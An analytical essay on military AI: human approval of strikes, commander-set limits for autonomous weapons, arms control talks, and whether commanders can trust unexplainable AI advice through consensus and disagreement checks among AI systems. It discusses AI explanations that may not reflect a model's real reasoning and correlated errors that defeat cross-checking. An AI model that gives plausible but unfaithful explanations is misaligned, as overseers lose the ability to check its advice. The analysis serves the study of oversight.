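A reader commenting on the War Room podcast by Hill and colleagues objected that strategic decisions rarely need to be quick. Hill and Gerras partly agree. They say HWAI will probably work in some settings, and they focus their argument on high-intensity war. Even in such a war, the time available varies widely. A battery may have ten seconds to fire at a drone, a staff may have a day to decide whether to destroy a bridge, and a general may have a month to plan the next offensive.

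This leaves a gap in the case for EMAI, which is meant for highly uncertain decisions. Many of the fastest decisions in war are fairly simple, such as whether to shoot at a missile heading for a ship, while many of the most uncertain, such as whether to widen a war, leave time to deliberate. The bottleneck argument supports EMAI only for decisions that are both fast and uncertain, as when an aircraft with a dead transponder is two minutes from the base.

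There may be more of these decisions in future. If an enemy's software can change its plan every ten minutes, a staff that needs a day to decide will be responding to a plan the enemy has already dropped. How much this matters depends on whether the fast plans are good, and on how quickly troops, fuel and ammunition can move to carry them out.

### Responsibility and limits set beforehand

Accuracy is only part of the reason for wanting a person to approve a strike. Wilcox and Metcalf argue that handing command decisions to software separates violence from human moral agency. They want staff officers to treat a plan as their own, because a person will brief it and answer for the consequences. On their view, a person must still decide even if the software improves, because software cannot answer for the deaths it causes.

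A good reply from the bottleneck argument is that an officer who approves a target every 15 seconds can take the blame for a bad strike but has had little chance to prevent it. The intelligence officer who spent 20 seconds on each target claimed to have "zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval." If responsibility requires a real chance to say no, the army must give the officer more time or make somebody responsible for an earlier decision.

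Hill and Gerras go further and suggest that an AI designed to weigh the risk to people might choose more compassionately than an officer using AI built only to advise. They cite research by Shane Schweitzer and colleagues, in which people judged job applicants to be less human after hearing that an algorithm, rather than a human analyst, had selected them. If officers saw targets selected by an algorithm the same way, they could find it easier to approve killing them. But a study of hiring is weak evidence about targeting, and it offers no evidence that the AI would be compassionate.

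Petraeus and Flanagan agree with Hill and Gerras that the side that waits for human approval will lose, so they would make commanders responsible for setting limits before the mission starts. These limits would cover the area, duration, permitted targets, forbidden actions and conditions for calling off the attack. For example, a commander could let the machines attack armored vehicles in a defined corridor but require human confirmation for any target within 500 meters of a hospital or school. People would still make decisions about escalation and about whether a strike serves the political aim.

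In the earlier example, suppose 200 of the 240 recommendations fall within limits like these and 40 concern targets near a hospital. At a minute each, the officer can check those 40 in 40 minutes without a backlog. This approach looks like the best answer to Hill and Gerras for fast decisions. It also fits Directive 3000.09, which doesn't require approval of every shot.

The enemy can work out the limits too. If it parks all its vehicles near hospitals, the officer must again make 240 checks an hour. Jamming can also cut the link and make confirmation impossible, so the commander must decide in advance whether the machine will then hold fire. Petraeus and Flanagan also want commanders to specify what the machines should do in conditions nobody anticipated. A commander can order them to stop or withdraw, but any more ambitious order gives them the kind of judgment that defines EMAI.

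In Ukraine, jamming has so far pushed people out of the loop more than overload has. Petraeus and Flanagan report that drones on both sides increasingly switch to onboard programming when they lose contact with their operators. The Lieber Institute's *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop* (2026) says the war has left the requirement for human approval of every lethal engagement "effectively dead", and would make commanders responsible for the programs they select and the areas they mark on a map. "Dead" is too strong for now, since Petraeus and Flanagan count only thousands of drones with AI-assisted targeting, compared with millions that people control remotely.

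### Slowing the machines by agreement

If machine speed causes the problem, states could agree to keep their machines slow enough for people to follow. But in *Beyond Belief*, Hill and Gerras expect that arms control won't stop EMAI, because Russia and China have shrinking populations and rulers who distrust their own soldiers. Both also fear an American lead, and that fear may outweigh any reluctance to let machines kill.

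Population gives states a real incentive to save soldiers, but remotely piloted drones also do that, so the incentive does not lead directly to machines that decide for themselves. A ruler who distrusts the army's generals may welcome obedient machines, but may also worry about who can change their software and insist on approving important strikes personally. Ukraine does not fit this picture of an authoritarian state, yet it has been moving toward autonomy because its drones need to keep working when the enemy jams them.

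Fear of the United States is the more serious problem, and the American lead that Hill and Gerras recommend would give Russia and China more reason to hurry. Hill and Gerras acknowledge this paradox, but think "there is no seat at the arms control table without arms." They hope arms control can still prevent a destabilizing race and the spread of systems without safety controls. They say it would have to be unlike any earlier arms control, but do not describe how it would work.

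States banned blinding lasers in 1995, but that was an easier case. Armies kept the lasers they use for measuring distance and guiding bombs, and they had plenty of other ways to disable a soldier. If Hill and Gerras are right that the slower side loses, giving up EMAI would be a far greater sacrifice. Cheating would also be easier, because a battery that requires an officer's approval can look exactly like one that doesn't, and a software update could remove the requirement overnight.

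States have discussed autonomous weapons for thirteen years under the UN convention that produced the laser ban. By the midpoint of the convention's November 2026 conference in Geneva, 98 states supported a binding agreement, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. Mills (2026) reports in *UN Robot Arms Talks Collapse, No Binding Treaty Until 2028* that Russia, the United States and Israel opposed a binding treaty. The conference ended with a compromise to "elaborate" on a possible accord by 2028.

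This partly bears out Hill and Gerras's remark about the table. About a hundred states had seats but could not get a treaty past a few military powers. The United States, however, had both a seat and military strength, and opposed binding rules. Strength might help a government get an agreement it wants, but Hill and Gerras do not explain why a government that was ahead would still want one.

Narrower agreements may be easier to reach. In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The statement did not require either country to give up weapons and included no way to verify compliance.

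## How a commander could trust AI advice that nobody can explain

By the spring of 1863, the Union campaign against Vicksburg, a Confederate fortress on the Mississippi, had stalled. Major General Ulysses S. Grant decided to leave his supply lines, cross the river without a protected line of retreat, and march between two enemy forces to attack the city from the rear. His subordinate William Tecumseh Sherman expected a catastrophe, because he thought Grant was putting himself in a position that an "enemy would be glad to manoeuvre a year" to get him into. Sherman obeyed anyway, and Grant captured Vicksburg.

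Hill and Blair begin *Alien Oracles* with this story because they expect AI to put commanders in Sherman's position. The machine in their essay only gives advice, and a commander has to decide whether to follow a plan that looks absurd and may be brilliant. Their argument has three premises:

1. In some complex domains, advanced AI will show far better strategic judgment than people.
2. The more creative its advice is, the harder a commander will find it to understand right away.
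3. Nobody will have time to check whether the AI's explanation of its advice is accurate.

If all three hold, a commander who follows the advice risks lives for reasons nobody understands, and one who refuses it may lose to an enemy who took a similar machine's advice. Breaking Defense's *How AI Could Change The Art Of War*, reported from the War College, compares following the advice to blindly following GPS on a trip.

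Sherman had an easier problem than a commander given AI advice that nobody can explain. He understood Grant's plan and thought it was wrong, so he could name the danger and watch for it on the march. He also knew Grant and trusted him for reasons unrelated to the plan.

### How far games carry over to war

Hill and Blair's evidence for AI's superior judgment comes mostly from games. In 2016 Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo played the Go champion Lee Sedol. Its 37th move in the second game was pivotal, though experts at first took it for a mistake. DeepMind's AlphaStar later mastered the computer war game StarCraft II with strategies that top players found "unimaginably unusual." AlphaZero, also from DeepMind, became better than any human at chess, shogi and Go within hours by playing against itself.

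Self-play works so well in Go because a program can play millions of games under the real rules, each with an undisputed winner, and so learn which strange moves work. StarCraft is closer to war, since players act in real time and cannot see everything the enemy does. But its designers fixed what every unit can do, and the game leaves out events that could lose a war, such as an ally closing its airspace partway through.

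Lindsay (2023), Goldfarb's co-author, argues that commercial AI succeeds because of institutional conditions that may be missing in war. He expects armies to use AI mostly in their more orderly settings. The games are therefore fair evidence that AI could find a surprising way to allocate interceptors, but much weaker evidence that it could plan a campaign like Vicksburg. Hill and Blair want AI to shape decisions at the operational and strategic levels, where the comparison between games and war is weakest.

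### Whether people can learn the machine's ideas

Chess provides some evidence that people can learn an AI's original ideas. Schut, Tomasev and colleagues (2025) extracted concepts from AlphaZero and illustrated each with puzzles and their solutions. They tested four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, before and after the players studied them, and all four improved. The sample was tiny, though, and part of the gain may have come from practice.

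Hill and Blair claim only that creative advice will be hard to understand immediately, and the grandmasters had time to study. Armies also have time to study in peacetime. If an AI keeps winning simulated river crossings by a method that looks wrong, officers can spend months working out why it works. They would then find the same method much less baffling in a real war.

### What an explanation is worth

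Hill and Blair compare an AI's explanation of its own advice to a parent's story about Santa Claus. The story accounts for the presents and satisfies the child, but the presents didn't get there that way. Hill and Blair offer no measurements to support the analogy.

Research on a chess program gives some support to their worry. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, studied a neural network that plays at grandmaster level and processes each position in a series of layers. The early layers encoded human concepts, such as control of the center, with up to 85 percent accuracy. In the deeper layers, which drive its superior play, accuracy fell to between 50 and 65 percent. An explanation in ordinary chess terms could therefore miss much of what produces the move. However, the study did not measure how often an AI's stated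 reasons match its real ones.

It is easier to check whether the facts in an explanation are true. Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, tested 15 AI models without internet access. Only about half of the legal rules the models cited were correct, and the rest were the wrong rules or did not exist.

Explanations can also do harm. Ryseff (2024), in *Mastering Human-Machine Warfighting Teams*, reports that in repeated experiments, explanations made people defer to AI more without making the team more accurate. He thinks this happens partly because people assume a teammate is truthful unless they notice signs of deception, and an AI never shows the usual signs.

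A trivia tournament suggests an exception. Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Take the Wheel*, had 23 experienced players compete alongside AI teammates. On some questions, a team gave its own answer, saw two AI suggestions with explanations, and then made a final choice. Explanations that cited specific clues in the question, which players could check against the question itself, helped people abandon wrong answers 12 percent more often.

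This suggests a partial way around the third premise. A commander may never learn how the AI arrived at its plan, but can ask which facts the plan depends on. If the plan requires a certain bridge to be standing, the commander can send a drone to check.

### When people refuse good advice

Hill and Blair also worry that commanders will be too slow to accept good advice. They cite a 2024 Carnegie Endowment simulation of a Taiwan crisis. They say leaders in the simulation hesitated to act on AI recommendations and slowed decisions by questioning the system's logic.

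For *How AI Might Affect Decisionmaking in a National Security Crisis*, Chivvis and Kavanagh (2024) gathered technology and regional experts to discuss an imaginary Chinese blockade. They offered the group a hypothetical AI assistant that could propose military action and explain the likely consequences. The experts immediately wanted to know more about the system and to weigh its advice against that of the people around the table. Chivvis and Kavanagh also thought a delay could be worthwhile if the AI made people question their assumptions. No national leaders were making decisions and the AI was imaginary, so the simulation provides informed opinion about what might happen.

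In 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing 290 people. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected its answer. That answer was neither creative nor obscure, so making advice easier to understand won't always get people to accept it.

Evidence of reliability might help more. In Kahn and colleagues' aircraft-identification experiment, West Point cadets changed their answers 8.5 percent of the time when told that the adviser had been extensively tested, and 4.6 percent when told it was still being tested. Whether the adviser was an AI or a human made almost no difference. This resembles what Hill and Blair call justified trust, which is based on evidence that a system is reliable. But the advice was right or wrong at random, so the supposedly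 well-tested adviser was no more accurate than the other. The cadets trusted a statement about testing, and an army would have to make sure such statements were true.

### The two calibration gates

Hill and Blair's solution is to check AI systems against each other at machine speed. They adapt two procedures from the artillery, Blair's field.

- **Calibration by consensus.** Before the guns fire, independent calculations of how to aim them must match within a set tolerance. In the same way, several AI systems, perhaps with different algorithms or training data, would work on one problem. Their advice would earn trust if they converged.
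- **Calibration by disagreement.** Gunners expect the first shell to miss. An observer reports where it landed, and they correct their aim until they are confident enough to fire in earnest. Conflicting advice from the AI systems would likewise be a warning of bad data or hidden bias, and a person would investigate before anyone acted.

Without such gates, Hill and Blair think, a human on the loop will either approve everything or slow the machines to human speed.

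A match is easy to define for a gun, because the barrel's direction and angle are numbers, but much harder to define for plans. If two systems both recommend attacking from the north, but one wants two brigades at dawn and the other three at dusk, somebody has to decide whether they agree. Hill and Blair don't say how. Their gate is best suited to narrow questions, such as whether a convoy is hostile.

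Even then, agreement is reassuring only if the systems tend to make different mistakes. Two gunners who copy the same wrong map reference, for example, will get matching results and shell the wrong village.

Suppose three systems judge whether convoys are hostile, and each is wrong 10 percent of the time. If their errors are independent, all three are wrong in 0.1 percent of cases (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1). Now suppose that false radar data misleads all three in 5 percent of cases. In the other 95 percent, their errors are independent, and each system's overall error rate is still 10 percent.

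| | Independent errors | Shared cause in 5% of cases |
|---|---|---|
| All three right | 72.9% | 80.8% |
| They disagree | 27.0% | 14.2% |
| All three wrong | 0.1% | 5.0% |
| Share of unanimous answers that are wrong | 1 in 730 | 1 in 17 |

The individual systems are equally accurate in both columns, but the shared cause makes a unanimous mistake about 50 times as likely. It also roughly halves the number of disagreements, so an officer who judged the gates by how rarely they raised an alarm would mistake the worse arrangement for the better one.

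Independent errors also give an officer more disagreements to resolve. In the earlier example of 240 recommendations an hour, the systems would disagree about 65 times an hour if their errors were independent, and 34 times with the shared cause. An officer who needs a minute for each disagreement can keep up with 34 an hour but not 65.

### How often AI systems err together

Research suggests that language models often share errors. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time, whereas picking wrong answers at random would have produced a match 33 percent of the time. More accurate models shared more errors, even when their companies and designs differed. In the Colombian law test, models that got a question wrong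 chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average.

Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, found 17 of 330 competition mathematics questions (5.2 percent) that all 67 models got wrong. Any three of the models were therefore all wrong at least that often. The questions were not multiple-choice, so the models may have given different wrong answers, which a consensus gate could catch.

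Forecasts are closer to military advice. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, gave 568 forecasting questions to three models from different companies and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. By the usual formula for averaging correlated estimates, three such forecasters are about as useful as 1.2 independent ones. That probably overstates the problem, because if two good forecasters both give an event a 70 percent chance and it doesn't happen, their errors match even though neither made a mistake. The models, which included GPT-4o, are also old.

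None of these tests involved military plans or an enemy. An exam question that misleads several models does so by accident, but an enemy would look for decoys and false signals that fool them all. Buying software from three companies does not help against this if all three programs rely on the same radar.

An army could instead choose systems with different weaknesses and give them separate sources of data. *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (2026) supports this approach. On 113 questions from a forecasting tournament, the best combinations were made up of accurate forecasters that made different errors. Kim and colleagues' results suggest that such systems will be hard to find, because the most accurate models tend to make the same errors. The army would also have to use exercises to measure how often its systems fail together, since testing each one separately cannot show this.

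### The plan only one system finds

Consensus can also block a good idea. For 98.4 percent of the multiple-choice questions in the Colombian law test, at least one of the 15 models was right. A majority vote was right on only 84.3 percent, because it often discarded a correct answer that a minority had found. The best single model was right on 90.5 percent.

The same problem arises in Hill and Blair's opening story. If one AI had proposed Grant's plan and two had reasoned like Sherman, the consensus gate would have stopped the plan. The disagreement would then have gone to a human commander, who would have faced the dilemma the gates were meant to solve, because by the second premise the commander could not have understood the plan well enough to see that it was right.

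The commander may also be bad at choosing between the machines. Trivia teams whose first answer was wrong usually benefited from listening to the AI. But when one of their two AI teammates agreed with the wrong answer, they failed to adopt a correct suggestion 64.5 percent of the time. A general who dislikes Grant's plan could make the same mistake, because two machines would agree with the general.

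Very strong systems might all find the same surprising plan, as several good Go programs might all find Move 37. But the more alike the systems are, the more likely they are to share a mistake. When only one system proposes a plan, it might be better to have the others attack it in simulation than vote on it. Finding a flaw in a plan is often easier than finding a good plan, and a plan that survived would deserve some trust even if no other system had ranked it first.

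### Strategy has no ranging shot

The artillery comparison has another flaw. When a shell misses, the observer can see both the crater and the target, so he knows which way to correct. When two AI systems disagree, the commander has no known correct answer to compare theirs with. If only one answer can be right, at least one system must be wrong, but the disagreement does not show which. Three systems that agree could also all be wrong, like three shells that land close together 300 meters from the target.

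A gunner who misses can also correct his aim and fire again, whereas Grant could not repeat his march on Vicksburg with a small correction. Some operations can begin with a test, such as a probing attack or a first step that the army can reverse, and a commander who distrusts a plan could ask the AI for a version that does. Surprise attacks usually can't begin this way, because the test would warn the enemy.

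Hill and Blair conclude that trust comes from results and experience. To be 95 percent sure that a system fails in fewer than one decision in a hundred, an army needs about 300 decisions in a row without a failure. It could collect that many for a missile battery in exercises, but no general will see 300 campaigns. Software updates make the problem worse, since a new version may behave differently from the one commanders learned to trust.

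### The commander as the AI's agent

Hill and Blair describe commanders who carry out an AI's strategy, whereas people usually worry about machines that carry out human orders badly. With the gates in place, a commander would follow advice the systems agreed on and step in when they disagreed.

It is hard to carry out even a good plan without understanding it. Suppose the AI tells a battalion to leave a ridge at dawn, and fog delays the move for three hours. An officer who knew the move was meant to draw enemy artillery away from a bridge could decide whether it was still worth making. One who knew only the order would have to ask the AI again, and might not be able to reach it.

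The enemy will try to interpret the plan too. Experts in the Carnegie workshop found China's intentions very hard to read when they could not tell whether an AI or a person had chosen its moves. A commander who cannot explain a maneuver will struggle to convince the other side that it isn't the start of a wider war.

Wilcox and Metcalf reply to *Alien Oracles*. They cite War College experiments in which language models lacked reliable calculation, geographical reasoning and long-term memory, but accept that the technology has since improved. They want officers to own their plans, so they would have planners think about a problem before giving it to an AI, and stop using the AI whenever they no longer understand the plan. That rule would protect a staff against plausible nonsense, but it would also rule out the advice Hill and Blair consider most valuable.

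In *The U.S. Army, Artificial Intelligence, and Mission Command*, Jensen and Kwon (2025) have soldiers direct the machines. A soldier states the objective, its purpose and any limits, and the machines carry it out. Benjamin Jensen, a strategy scholar and Army reserve officer, applied a similar idea to headquarters in a 2025 forecast, American University's *AI is About to Radically Alter Military Command Structures*. He expects AI agents to take over routine staff work such as combining intelligence and drafting plans. Staffs could then shrink, which would make command posts harder to find and destroy.

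Jensen's team at CSIS compared ways of organizing such a staff in scenarios involving a Chinese blockade of Taiwan, a missile campaign and an invasion. CSIS's *Agentic Warfare and the Future of Military Operations* also includes this work. The team preferred an "Adaptive Staff Model", in which people and AI agents keep revising the plan together and give the commander a set of options. Jensen reports that this model outperformed the alternatives in each scenario. Because the team compared staff designs, a commander cannot use the result to judge whether to trust a particular plan.

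In both forecasts, fewer people do routine analysis, but those who remain need different skills in each. Jensen's officers spend the time saved on "what if" questions and choose among options they understand. Hill and Blair's commander has to work out why the machines give conflicting advice, perhaps about a plan nobody in the headquarters could have written. A smaller staff would have fewer people to help with that and fewer junior posts where officers could learn to do it.
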